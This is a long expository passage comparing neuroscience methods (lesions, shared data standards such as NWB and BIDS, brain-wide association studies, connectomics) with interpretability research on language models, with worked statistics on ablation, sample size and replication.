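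A hypothetical component shows how much the results can differ. It outputs 4 on the three-quarters of inputs whose correct answer is A, and 12 on the rest, whose correct answer is B. Later layers answer A if the value is between 3 and 5, and B if it is above 5. They produce nonsense if it is below 3, a range that never came up in training.

| Ablation | Value passed on | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
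| None | 4 or 12, as the input requires | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0% |
| Mean | 6 | 25% |
| Resampled | 4 or 12, at random | 62.5% |
| Optimal | 4 | 75% |

The resampled figure is the probability that the borrowed value suits the input, (0.75 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.25). Without any information from the component, the later layers could do no better than answer A every time, which is right on 75% of inputs. Losing the information therefore lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points, and any further drop comes from the replacement value. Zero ablation overstates the component's importance by a factor of four.

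Zero and mean ablation both pass on values that the component never produces. Jazayeri described the same problem with unnatural brain activity to the Simons Foundation. Optimal ablation reduces this problem, but it requires a search for the best constant, and the result depends on the inputs and performance measure used. Resampling needs no search and uses only values that the component produces, though those values may not fit the input they are combined with.

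### What would count as a lesion

Self-repair happens within a single run of the network, with no change to its weights. The backup heads existed before the ablation and learn nothing from it, so they resemble the mouse's second hemisphere more than a brain recovering from injury. Unless training resumes, a network with an ablated head responds to a given prompt the same way however many times it is run, so the distinction between temporary silencing and a permanent lesion has no equivalent.

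The closest match for a lesion is ablation followed by more training. In 2024, Michelle Lo and colleagues removed the neurons most closely associated with a concept from small language models, then retrained the models, which quickly regained their performance. The concept had moved partly to earlier layers and partly to neurons that already responded to related ideas. This looks like takeover rather than disruption, because other parts of the network had changed what they represented. Guo, Syed and colleagues' work on unlearning suggests that the choice of target matters, since edits to the components that look up a fact were harder to reverse with further training.

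Components can also change roles without any damage. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same during training while the heads that carry it out change. A researcher who finds that a skill has moved to other components after an ablation should therefore check how much it moves in an undamaged copy given the same training.

Retraining a model on the task it has lost still differs from the finch experiment because it gives the model practice. A closer match would be to ablate a component and then train the model on text that doesn't use the skill. If the skill came back anyway, the parts that produce it had probably survived and only needed to adjust to losing input from the ablated component, as HVC seems to have done.

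## Shared data, software and standards (2014 to 2026)

Otchy and colleagues could compare lesions with temporary silencing because they ran both experiments themselves, on the same task. Comparing recordings from different laboratories is much harder. Since 2014, neuroscientists have tried to make it easier by agreeing on file standards, opening public archives and, in one case, running the same experiment in 12 laboratories. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can all download the same network, but much of what they share describes a model that its developer will soon replace.

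### Why a recording was hard to reuse

Kleinfeld and Griesbeck (2005), in *From Art to Engineering*, called much of single-neuron recording more an art form than a science. Two investigators were unlikely to record the same neurons, or even the same small group, and each worked in their own way. Nobody had a good way to combine their results.

A Neuropixels recording is a table of voltages, with a row for each recording site and a column for each moment. Other researchers can't use the table without knowing how many columns were recorded per second, where each site was in the brain, and what the animal was seeing and doing. Rübel, Tritt and colleagues (2022), in *The Neurodata Without Borders ecosystem for neurophysiological data science*, point out that computer scientists have known for decades how to store such tables efficiently. The hard part is the metadata, the information needed to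 interpret the numbers. It often varies even within one laboratory, as people buy new equipment and design new experiments.

Timing shows how a small omission can ruin a dataset. Suppose one computer records the voltages, another shows the pictures, and their clocks differ by 20 parts in a million. After an hour they disagree by

3,600 s × 0.00002 = 0.072 s

A neuron in a mouse's visual cortex typically responds about 40 milliseconds after a picture appears. A 72-millisecond timing error could make it seem to respond before the picture appears. The person who made the recording may know how to correct for this, but someone who downloads the files five years later probably won't.

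### A common language for recordings

Neurodata Without Borders (NWB), which began in 2014, is a standard for recordings from cells made with electrodes or calcium imaging. An NWB file holds the measurements from one experiment, the stimuli, the animal's behaviour and the metadata needed to understand them. It can store the raw voltages with the spike times extracted from them, so another researcher can repeat the spike sorting. Every stream of data uses a common clock.

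Rübel and colleagues argue that a rigid format would fail because experiments keep changing. They designed the current version, NWB 2, as a language with a fixed core vocabulary that laboratories can extend for new kinds of data. They also separated the definitions from the software that stores the files, so changing one needn't break the other. By 2022, more than 53 laboratories and research organisations were using it.

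Many of these files go to DANDI, a public archive for cell recordings. *A guide to the BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network data ecosystem* reports that it held nearly 500 terabytes from 6 species in 2023. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* more recently reports about 885 terabytes from roughly 12,000 subjects and 21 species. By 2025, users had downloaded more than 8,000 terabytes, about nine times the archive's size.

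Downloads are weak evidence of reuse, since one person may download the same file many times and never publish anything. Magland, Ly and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating analysis of open neurophysiology data on the DANDI Archive*, report that many researchers still struggle to find relevant datasets or don't know how to open them. Their remedy is a language-model chat assistant that guides people through the archive.

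### Folders for brain scans

fMRI researchers already had usable file formats, but every laboratory arranged and named its files differently. The Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS), introduced in 2016, specifies a folder hierarchy, file-naming rules and some standard metadata, such as the timing of events in a task. *The brain imaging data structure*, the article that introduced it, says that the lack of a widely adopted standard had made sharing and reuse "difficult if not impossible", even within a laboratory. *A comparison of neuroelectrophysiology databases* notes that converting data to NWB takes more work than converting it to BIDS, because the measurements have to go into the NWB file, whereas BIDS can leave them in the formats each field already uses. The extra work makes NWB files more uniform.

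Because BIDS folders are predictable, one program can process any laboratory's scans. The free program fMRIPrep reads a BIDS dataset, uses the metadata to select the processing steps, corrects for head movement and aligns each brain to a standard one. It leaves few choices to the user, so two laboratories that run the same version prepare their data in much the same way and share any mistakes in the program.

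The public archive OpenNeuro accepts scans in BIDS format. *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data* reports that its managers searched for publications that had used the archive's datasets, checked each one by hand and found 165. Researchers had reused 111 of the datasets, and the most popular appeared in 28 publications. One paper combined 40 datasets. Collecting all the reused data again would have taken more than 21,000 scanning visits and cost over $21 million, at the managers' estimate of $1,000 a visit. Many of these studies would never have happened if the researchers had needed to pay for the scans, so that figure overstates the money saved.

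The value of some data reuse is hard to measure in dollars. Eklund and colleagues ran their 3 million test analyses on scans that other laboratories had made public. Without those scans, the problem with clusters might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### A survey without a hypothesis

The Allen Institute collected recordings for other people to use, whereas most shared recordings come from experiments designed to answer a particular question. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023) describes two surveys of the mouse visual system. One used calcium imaging to record over 63,000 neurons in six areas of cortex, and the other used Neuropixels probes to record over 40,000 units in the same areas and in regions beneath them. The mice simply watched a screen showing moving stripes, photographs, film clips and plain grey. The institute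 released the data before publishing its own analyses.

By the end of 2022, 104 papers and preprints had reused the Allen surveys, with first authors at 50 institutions. de Vries and colleagues also examined CRCNS, an archive that a single laboratory launched in 2008 without requiring a particular format. They found that researchers had reused only 28 of its 150 datasets. The contrast suggests that documentation and a common format encourage reuse, but the Allen surveys were also far larger than most recordings in CRCNS, so format can't explain the whole difference.

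Some of the reuse was unrelated to the survey's purpose. To reach the thalamus, the probes had to pass through the hippocampus, and at least three outside groups studied the neurons recorded there. One found hippocampal neurons that responded to particular moments in a film, but only when the frames were in the right order. Buccino and colleagues used the raw voltages to compare spike-sorting programs. Other researchers have used the surveys to check their own results. *Flexible neural population dynamics...* (2024) reports new recordings from only five mice, all female, and confirms part of its findings in Allen recordings from 24 mice of both sexes.

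### One experiment in many laboratories

The Allen Institute achieves uniformity by doing everything in one place, but most neuroscience happens in small, separate laboratories. The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) set out to standardise work across such laboratories. Abbott, Angelaki and colleagues (2017) explained at its launch, in *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*, that its members wanted to study how the whole mouse brain makes a decision. The members agreed on one task, one apparatus design and one data-processing method.

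In the task, a striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a small LEGO wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earns a drop of water, while a wrong one brings a burst of noise and a short wait. The patch is sometimes faint or absent, but for runs of 20 to 100 trials, one side has an 80% chance of being correct. A mouse that notices this can do better than chance even when no patch appears, and the trained mice chose correctly on 58.7% of such trials.

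The IBL first showed that 140 mice in seven laboratories learned and performed the task in much the same way. It then tested whether the recordings were equally consistent. In *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025), ten laboratories aimed a Neuropixels probe along the same path through visual cortex, hippocampus and thalamus. They counted a result as reproducible if an analyst couldn't tell from the data which laboratory it came from.

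Even hitting the same spot was difficult. On average, the probes entered the brain 0.36 millimetres from the planned point. Experimenters had moved some of them on purpose to avoid blood vessels, but that explained only about 0.1 millimetres. The team thinks the rest arose mainly because landmarks on the skull are an imperfect guide to the brain below. The probes were also off by an average of 7.5 degrees, which would move the tip of a 4-millimetre insertion by about half a millimetre:

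4 mm × sin(7.5°) ≈ 0.52 mm

No laboratory was systematically worse than the others. All ten followed the same protocol and made a similar error in angle, because the standard atlas of the mouse brain is slightly tilted relative to the coordinates that surgeons use. A single laboratory would have had trouble noticing the tilt, but with about 100 insertions the IBL could measure it and publish a correction.

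The electrical measurements agreed better. The number of neurons found, their firing rates and the background noise did not differ significantly between laboratories. Across all combinations of measurement and region, only spike size in visual cortex differed. Banga and colleagues found less consistency in what the neurons responded to. In one part of the thalamus, neurons in one laboratory hardly changed their firing on average when the mouse began to move, while those in another changed a lot. In visual cortex, one laboratory found more neurons responding to the stimulus in all four of its mice. The team couldn't explain these outliers by the animals' behaviour, the way they turned the wheel or the position of the neurons.

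This is a concern for papers from single laboratories, because researchers often assign a function to a brain region based on the share of its neurons that respond to some event. Summaries of each neuron's response to many aspects of the task were more consistent across laboratories. A classifier could use these summaries to identify a neuron's brain region, but not the laboratory that recorded it.

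### What the quality rules did

Before making these comparisons, Banga and colleagues discarded many of their recordings. They published ten of their criteria as a set called RIGOR, which other laboratories can apply to their own data. Some criteria cover a whole recording, which must, for instance, yield at least one good neuron for every ten channels in each region and show no sudden probe movement or activity resembling epilepsy. Others cover single neurons, whose spikes must be large enough and must not include too many from other cells.

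| Stage | Recordings removed | Recordings left |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings at the shared site | | 121 |
| Equipment failed or brain tissue could not be examined | 18 | 103 |
| Failed the RIGOR rules | 16 | 87 |
| Mouse completed too few trials | 5 | 82 |

Ten of the 16 recordings that failed RIGOR failed because of noisy channels. Many of the discarded recordings were obvious outliers, so removing them made the laboratories' data more alike. But Banga and colleagues didn't test alternative sets of rules, so their results can't show which of the ten rules matter most or whether the thresholds are right.

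### The map of 2025

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), the main result, was published in September 2025. It reports data from 699 probe insertions in 139 mice, made by 12 laboratories and covering 279 brain areas. Spike sorting produced 621,733 units, which headlines reported as more than half a million neurons, but many of these units mix spikes from several cells. Only 75,708, about 12%, passed the tests for a well-isolated neuron, and the main analyses used 62,857 of those.

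Nor did anyone record these neurons together. The laboratories used at most two probes at a time, over 459 sessions, and pooled the results. An average session contributed

75,708 / 459 ≈ 165 well-isolated neurons

The map therefore shows what neurons in each area tend to do during the task, but for most pairs of areas it can't show how they interact from moment to moment. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* tries to fill this gap with a model trained to infer activity in the areas that a session missed. The training data were 20 of the sessions, each covering three to seven of eight chosen areas.

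Signals about the stimulus were the most localised. They reached the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42, then appeared in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 or more. With the other features of the task held constant, only 0.5% of neurons responded differently to left and right stimuli in the first tenth of a second. In the tenth of a second before the wheel moved, 4% fired differently for left and right choices. These neurons were spread across the brain, and some of the strongest signals were in the hindbrain, which most research on decisions had ignored. The speed of the wheel could be read from activity in 163 of 201 areas.

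Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems serve a given behaviour. Recordings alone can't establish that, because a region may be active only because it received a copy of the command to move. Researchers would have to silence regions to find out which ones the behaviour depends on.

Reward produced the most widespread response. It "lit up the brain like a Christmas tree", co-founder Alexandre Pouget said in the International Brain Laboratory's *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025). But the mice licked to drink their reward, and activity in many areas rose and fell about ten times a second, in step with the licking. Meshulam and colleagues suspect that much of the response is to movement rather than to reward. Standardisation was a disadvantage here because every recording has the same ambiguity. If the 12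 laboratories had each used a different task, some of them might have separated reward from licking.

The task also accounts for only about 5% of the variability in the neurons' activity, according to the International Brain Laboratory. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist who helped start the BRAIN Initiative, told Science Media Centre Spain in *First "Complete" Map of Brain Activity in Mice Revealed* (2025) that the work was an important advance but lagged behind optical methods in the number of neurons recorded. Those methods, however, can't easily reach the hindbrain, where some of the map's most surprising signals were.

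### What standards cost

A field that adopts a standard too early may settle on one that suits older experiments but not newer ones. *Methods for Specifying Scientific Data Standards and Modeling Relationships* lists several formats that were competing around 2016, including one designed to store the results of spike sorting. If everyone had adopted that format, researchers using calcium imaging would have had nowhere to put their images. NWB's extensions reduce this risk, but if every laboratory writes its own, their files will again be hard to compare. *NDI* (García Murillo, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) avoids a common file format. Its software lets an analyst request the same kind of data in the same way, however the original laboratory stored it, but somebody still has to describe each laboratory's files to the software.

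Standards and archives also need money every year, long after the papers announcing them appear. The Allen Institute built a website that displayed summary plots for every cell in its imaging survey, but didn't do the same for later surveys, partly because of the cost. DANDI depends on the BRAIN Initiative, whose budget has shrunk while the archive has grown. A year without funding can do more harm to an archive than to a planned experiment, because the archive may lose the staff who answer questions and keep the software working.

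### Shared tools for artificial networks

Interpretability researchers start with much of this uniformity, because everyone who downloads a model's published weights has the same network. They don't have to standardise surgery or probe placement. TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda started in 2022, loads many open-weight language models and gives matching activations the same names, so code that ablates a head in one model needs few changes to work on another. Another free library, nnsight, lets researchers read and change activations while running a model's original code. They can run the same experiments remotely through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service with US government funding that hosts models too large for most university computers.

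Researchers also share results on the website Neuronpedia, where anyone can look up a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and see which passages of text activate it. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is the closest match to the Allen surveys. It provides SAEs for every layer of two of the company's open-weight Gemma 2 models, so researchers who can't afford to train SAEs can still study them.

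These tools standardise access to the network, but not what to measure or how good a measurement has to be. Vocabulary also varies. In *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), "saliency" means how informative a neuron's activation is about whether a concept is present, which differs from its meaning in "saliency map". Knauer and colleagues built their own explorer because the only other one they knew of, Neuronpedia, centres on SAE features, and they wanted to study single neurons in a network that makes predictions from tabular data. Their program runs a permutation test on the concept labels and corrects for the number of tests. When they tried it on hospital records, fewer than 1% of neurons passed. That check is built into one program and isn't a standard for the field. Interpretability has benchmarks, but no set of minimum rules like RIGOR that researchers routinely apply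 before they publish a feature.

The biggest difference is how long the shared material lasts. De Vries and colleagues attribute astronomers' success with shared data partly to having only one sky, with an agreed system of coordinates. Mouse brains are similar enough for researchers to place neurons from 139 animals in one atlas. Language models have no common atlas. A new model's activations may differ in size from those an SAE was trained on, and even if they don't, training will generally have put different information in each direction. When Google replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3, its researchers had to train a new suite of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2.

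When researchers move to a new model, the software usually remains usable because its developers can add support for that model. The old SAEs still work, but only on the old model. If that model has open weights, others can still check past findings as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights. Anthropic never released the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet, in which it found over 30 million features. It withdrew the model from service in 2025, and nobody outside the company can now test whether those features did what their labels describe.

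## Brain-wide association studies and findings from a single model (2013 to 2026)

The features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet may not appear in other models. Neuroscientists have a similar problem whenever they scan a small group of people and draw a conclusion about people in general. In 2022 they learned that the groups typically used in brain-wide association studies, a popular kind of study, had been far too small. Interpretability researchers often study a single model, which is enough for some claims but far too little for others.

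### Correlating brains with traits

A brain-wide association study looks for links between differences in people's brains and differences in their abilities or symptoms. Researchers measure a feature of each person's brain, such as the thickness of the cortex in one region. Another common measure is resting-state functional connectivity, which is how closely the fMRI signals of two regions rise and fall together while the person lies still. They then correlate the measure with a trait, such as a memory score, across participants. The square of the correlation *r* is the share of the trait's variation that the brain measure accounts for, so a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1%.

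Concern about small studies had been growing since 2013, when an influential analysis estimated the median *statistical power* of neuroscience studies at 21%. Power is the probability of detecting an effect that exists, so a typical study would miss a real effect about four times in five. Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. If researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are correct, then with 21% power they detect 21 of the correct ideas, while a 5% significance threshold lets through 45 of the 900 wrong ones. Only about a third of their positive results are then real. With 80% power, nearly two-thirds would be real.

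Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed the 730 studies behind that estimate and found large differences in power between subfields, which a single median hides. Power was especially low in studies that tested a few genes chosen in advance. It was also extremely low wherever the pooled evidence showed no effect, partly because no study has much chance of detecting an effect close to zero.

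### What 25 people can show

The median brain-imaging study has about 25 participants, according to *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022). Even if a brain measure and a trait are completely unrelated, they will show some correlation by luck in a group of that size. These chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1), where *n* is the number of people, and 99% of them fall within 2.58 standard deviations of zero:

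2.58 / √24 ≈ 0.53

An exact calculation gives a margin of 0.51 for groups of 25. Marek and colleagues found a margin of 0.52 when they repeatedly drew groups of that size from a large dataset. Two such groups could therefore easily lead to opposite conclusions about the same brain measure.

To detect a true correlation *r* with 80% power at the 5% level, researchers need roughly

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / r)²

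people. The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the required power. For a correlation of 0.1, the answer is 28², or about 780. Halving the correlation quadruples the number.

| People scanned | Smallest significant correlation | Power to detect a true correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.40 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 780 | 0.07 | 80% |

In a study of 25 people, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to count as significant. If the true correlation is 0.1, the study will usually miss it, and any significant result will overstate its size about fourfold or more. Roughly one in ten of the significant results will even have the wrong sign. This happens even when researchers do nothing improper, because only overestimates can pass the threshold. Anyone who uses such published results to plan the next study will recruit too few people.

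A stricter significance threshold makes the overstatement worse. Correcting for multiple comparisons was the right remedy in the dead salmon study, where there was no real effect to detect. But at the corrected threshold that Marek and colleagues used (*p* < 10⁻⁷), a sample of 25 people would have to show a correlation above 0.8 to reach significance. They calculated that detecting a true correlation of 0.06 with 80% power takes about 2,200 people without the correction and 9,500 with it.

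### A test on 50,000 people

Marek and colleagues could measure the problem directly because three large projects had made their scans available:

| Project | People | Ages | Resting scan per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study | 11,874 | 9–10 | 20 minutes |
| Human Connectome Project | 1,200 | 22–35 | 60 minutes |
| UK Biobank | 35,735 | 40–69 | 6 minutes |

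The main analysis used only the 3,928 children in the ABCD data who had at least eight minutes of scanning almost free of head movement. It correlated cortical thickness and connectivity with 41 measures of cognition, mental health and background, which gave about 11 million correlations.

The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.01. Chance would produce about the same median in a group of 3,927 people (0.674 / √3,927 ≈ 0.011), so the typical link may not exist. The strongest 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06, compared with a cutoff of about 0.04 expected by chance, so some of the links are real. The largest correlation that replicated in separate data was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the trait.

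Better measurement would help only a little. Repeated measurements of cortical thickness already agree almost perfectly, with a reliability above 0.96. Connectivity in the ABCD data is much noisier, at 0.48, and the cognitive tests have a reliability of 0.90. By the formula that Vul and colleagues used, perfect measurement would raise an observed correlation of 0.16 to about 0.24:

0.16 / √(0.48 × 0.90) ≈ 0.24

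To test replication, Marek and colleagues divided the children into two halves matched on age, sex, family income and six other characteristics. They counted a replication as successful when the association passed the same significance threshold, with the same sign, in both halves. Because it had to pass in both, the success rate was roughly the square of the power in one half. With 1,964 children in each half, 25% of replications succeeded at *p* < 0.05, which corresponds to a power of 50%. With fewer than 500 children in each half, the rate was around 5%.

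The correlations were similar in size in the other two datasets. When Marek and colleagues cut all three datasets to 900 people each, the strongest 1% of correlations between connectivity and cognitive ability started at 0.11 in ABCD, 0.12 in the Human Connectome Project and 0.09 in UK Biobank. Chance alone would put the cutoff at about 0.086 in any group of 900, so the similar cutoffs are weaker evidence for small effects than they appear. The larger samples provide much stronger evidence.

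Replication problems continued into 2026, when *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* reported difficulty reproducing a published link between personality and connectivity, although it didn't rule the link out. Marek and colleagues point to genetics as a field that recovered from similar problems. Its early studies of single genes often failed to replicate, so geneticists pooled samples, some of which eventually exceeded a million people.

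### Ways to manage with fewer people

Researchers can combine thousands of connections into one pattern that predicts a trait. Marek and colleagues found that these multivariate methods predicted traits better than any single connection did. For crystallised intelligence (roughly, accumulated knowledge), the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.39 in new children, against 0.16 for the best single connection. But across all their multivariate models, the average correlation was 0.46 in the data used to build the model and only 0.17 in new data.

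Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that nobody should take the 0.46 seriously, because a flexible model can fit the noise in its own training data. When they shuffled the traits between people so that there was nothing to predict, they still got a correlation of about 0.5. The inflation disappeared when they used the standard safeguard, cross-validation, which builds the model on some of the participants, tests it on the rest, and rotates the groups. They also found that 75 to 500 people were enough for five of six traits in the Human Connectome Project data.

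One of those five traits was age, which Spisak and colleagues included for reference, and none was a psychiatric symptom, for which Marek and colleagues had found weaker links. With the prediction method that Marek and colleagues used, fewer than 500 people were enough for only three of the six traits. Spisak and colleagues warn against generalising from such a high-quality dataset. The two groups don't really disagree about the statistics, since both find that stronger links need fewer people. Spisak and colleagues estimate that replicating a link that explains 1% of the variation takes 801 people, close to the 780 above.

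A better choice of participants can also strengthen a correlation. If everyone in a memory study has nearly the same score, there is little variation to correlate with a brain measure, even if memory depends on it. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, selected more people from the extremes and fewer from the middle. For the link between age and total grey matter volume, this reduced the number of people needed for 80% replicability from about 200 to under 100. In the ABCD data, it raised the effect size by a factor of at least 1.4 for more than half of the links tested. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an effect 1.4 times as large needs roughly half as many people. Memory tests are cheap, so researchers could give one online to a large group and scan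 mainly the people with very high or low scores. The resulting correlation would exaggerate the link in the general population unless they reweighted the data.

Scanning the same people again sometimes increases effect sizes. In a study of ageing, a second scan increased the effect size for the link between age and grey matter by 156%, and further scans added little. But in the ABCD children, repeat scans weakened many links between brain structure and traits. A child may score worse after a bad night's sleep, while the volume of grey matter stays the same. Traits and brain structure can therefore be related across children but nearly unrelated over time within a child. The usual statistical models average these two relationships, and Kang and colleagues recommend estimating them separately.

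Researchers with a fixed budget also have to choose between scanning more people and scanning each person for longer. Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, examined this choice for 76 traits in nine datasets. Up to about 20 minutes per person, longer scans improved prediction almost as much as adding people. After that, adding people helped more. Starting from 200 people scanned for 14 minutes each, scanning 3.5 times as many people raised prediction accuracy for cognitive scores from 0.33 to 0.45. Scanning the original 200 for about four times as long raised it only to 0.40.

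Ooi and colleagues explain this by splitting the uncertainty of a prediction into two parts:

uncertainty ≈ a/N + b/(N × T)

Here *N* is the number of people, *T* is the scan time for each, and *a* and *b* depend on the trait. Longer scans shrink only the second part. They can still be a better use of money than adding people, because each new person costs money to recruit and test. With a budget of $1 million, overhead of $500 per person and scanning at $500 an hour, the best scan time was 34.5 minutes. The budget would cover about 1,270 people at that length. It would cover about 1,710 with ten-minute scans, but the predictions would be worse.

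### Many hours with a few brains

Neuroscientists can avoid much of the problem by comparing a person with themselves. In the Midnight Scan Club, ten adults each came for 12 scanning sessions that began at midnight. *Precision dynamical mapping using topological data analysis reveals a hub-like transition state* describes how each person was scanned for 300 minutes at rest and for hours more during tasks. One of the ten, Nico Dosenbach, was later the senior author of the study by Marek and colleagues. *Size and Topography of the Brain's Functional Networks with Psychotic Experiences, Schizophrenia* cites evidence that a precise map of one person's networks requires at least 40 to 60 minutes of data, far more than most studies collect.

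When the same brain does two tasks, differences between people add no noise to the comparison, and repeated scans average out much of the remaining noise. The effects also tend to be larger. Spisak and colleagues cite models that predict temporary states, such as pain, rather than lasting traits, and that were built from as few as 20 people but still worked in more than 600 others.

Detailed data from individuals can also show that a group average fits nobody well. *Brain activation during cognitive control tasks differs substantially between people* (2025) is based on about 12 hours of data from two people doing 22 tasks. Activity patterns differed substantially between the two people but were largely consistent within each.

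The two kinds of study answer different questions. *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* notes that people with depression respond less to rewards on average, but that little is known about what changes in one person's brain as depression develops or lifts. Conversely, scanning one person for longer cannot show how common a pattern is. If ten out of ten people have it, the true share of the population could still be as low as 74%, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. To raise that lower limit to 95%, researchers would need to find the pattern in 59 out of 59 people.

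Some studies now combine maps of individual brains with large samples. *Personalized functional brain network topography is associated with individual differences* reports that the layout of children's brain networks was linked to their cognition in 693 children and again in 6,972 others.

### What counts as the sample in interpretability

A developer that wants to know whether its own model contains a certain mechanism needs to study only that model, just as a surgeon planning an operation needs a map of only one patient's brain. The developer still has to test a good range of prompts. But for a claim about language models in general, each model counts as one participant, however many activations the researcher records from it.

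The formula from Ooi and colleagues has a close counterpart here, with models in place of people and prompts in place of minutes. Suppose that ablating some component lowers accuracy by an amount that varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and between prompts with one of 40. The uncertainty about the average effect is then

√(10² / models + 40² / (models × prompts per model))

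| Models | Prompts per model | Uncertainty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 |

Using 100 times as many prompts on one model hardly helps. Spreading the same 10,000 prompts over ten models cuts the uncertainty by two-thirds.

Brain-wide association studies need thousands of people because the associations are so weak, but interpretability doesn't necessarily need thousands of models. If a mechanism is either clearly present or clearly absent, a dozen models could be quite persuasive. But a researcher who correlates an internal measurement with a capability across models is doing the equivalent of a brain-wide association study, usually with a very small sample. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant, so if the true correlation is weaker than that, any significant result will overstate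 it.

Models also aren't independent of one another. Marek and colleagues kept siblings in the same half of the ABCD data so that similarities between them wouldn't be mistaken for replication. The different sizes of one model family are at least as closely related, since they usually share an architecture and much of their training text. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* notes that a result can replicate in new people from a similar population and still fail in a different one. Likewise, a circuit that appears in every size of one model family may not appear in other families.

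### What recurs and what doesn't

A numbered head in one network has no special relation to the head with the same number in a network trained from a different random start. A claim that particular heads in GPT-2 copy the name "Mary" therefore can't hold for other models as it stands. A claim about the general procedure might hold, if other models also have heads that copy the name to the end of the sentence. Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Tigges and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues, as evidence for this kind of stability. The algorithms stayed fairly consistent during training and across tasks and model sizes. Researchers therefore have better grounds for generalising about an algorithm than about the parts that run it, though the evidence is limited to a few tasks in related models.

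Sparse autoencoders vary even when the model stays the same. Hu and colleagues cite work from 2026 by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that individual features can differ between independently trained SAEs while the subspaces they occupy recur. A *subspace* is the set of all activations that a group of directions can build. In a simple case, the model's activation is the pair of numbers (3, 1), and two training runs learn different dictionaries:

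Run 1: (3, 1) = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

Run 2: (3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly and span the same plane, but they share no direction. A researcher with only the first run might name (1, 0) as a feature and never learn that it is missing from the second. The claim that the model keeps certain information somewhere in this plane would hold in both runs, but it is less useful to someone who wants to find one concept and switch it off. In a real SAE, the preference for few active items will rule out some alternative dictionaries, but evidently not all.

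Circuit searches can be unstable too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier work in which the circuit that researchers found changed with minor experimental choices, and other work in which circuits failed to generalise. Hu and colleagues note that the result of activation patching, for example, can depend on how the experimenter corrupts the original prompt and scores the output.

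If a search gives different circuits because it used too few prompts, adding prompts should make the results agree more closely, just as adding people to a study makes estimates of a correlation more consistent. If several circuits fit equally well, as in the tiny network with units A and B, more prompts of the same kind won't help. A researcher can tell which is happening by repeating the search with different random starts, prompts and scoring rules, and then again with more data. On a small model, this takes only some computing time.

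## Connectomics and what a wiring diagram predicts (1986 to 2026)

Unlike a search for a circuit in an artificial network, which starts from one task, connectomics starts by mapping every connection between the neurons in a piece of tissue. Researchers then ask what the connections do. The map is called a wiring diagram, or *connectome*, and neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much it can explain. The answer matters for artificial networks too, because anyone with a network's weights already has its complete wiring diagram.

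### From tissue to wiring diagram

The finest branches of a neuron are too thin for an ordinary light microscope to separate, so researchers use electron microscopes, usually on very thin slices. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, describe how they mapped about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain:

1. *Slicing.* A machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it, because losing several slices in a row could break the trail of every fibre that crossed the gap.
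2. *Imaging.* Five automated electron microscopes worked for about six months and produced 2 petabytes of images.
3. *Alignment.* Software stitched together about 95 million images and lined up each slice with the next, correcting for cracks and folds.
4. *Tracing.* A neural network judged which neighbouring points belonged to the same cell, and a program joined them into three-dimensional shapes. Other software located the synapses. In a check against 8,611 synapses that people had marked by hand, it found 89% of them, and 96% of its detections were real.
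5. *Proofreading.* People and error-finding programs looked for places where the tracing had broken one cell into pieces or fused several together. At first, 7,050 of the traced objects contained 17,753 neurons between them.

Axons take the most proofreading, because they are long and thin. One axon can need 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 a week. By September 2024, the mouse map had received more than a million corrections of all kinds, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, and many of those were still incomplete. The larger of the sample's two parts contains 84,035 separate neurons. Even at 100 corrections per axon and 500 a week, finishing them by hand would take

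84,035 × 100 / 500 ≈ 16,800 weeks

or more than 320 years of one person's work. At 1,000 corrections per axon, it would take ten times as long. Fortunately, the software traces dendrites, the branches that receive input, much more reliably. Researchers can therefore proofread one axon and identify most of the cells it connects to without correcting those cells as well.

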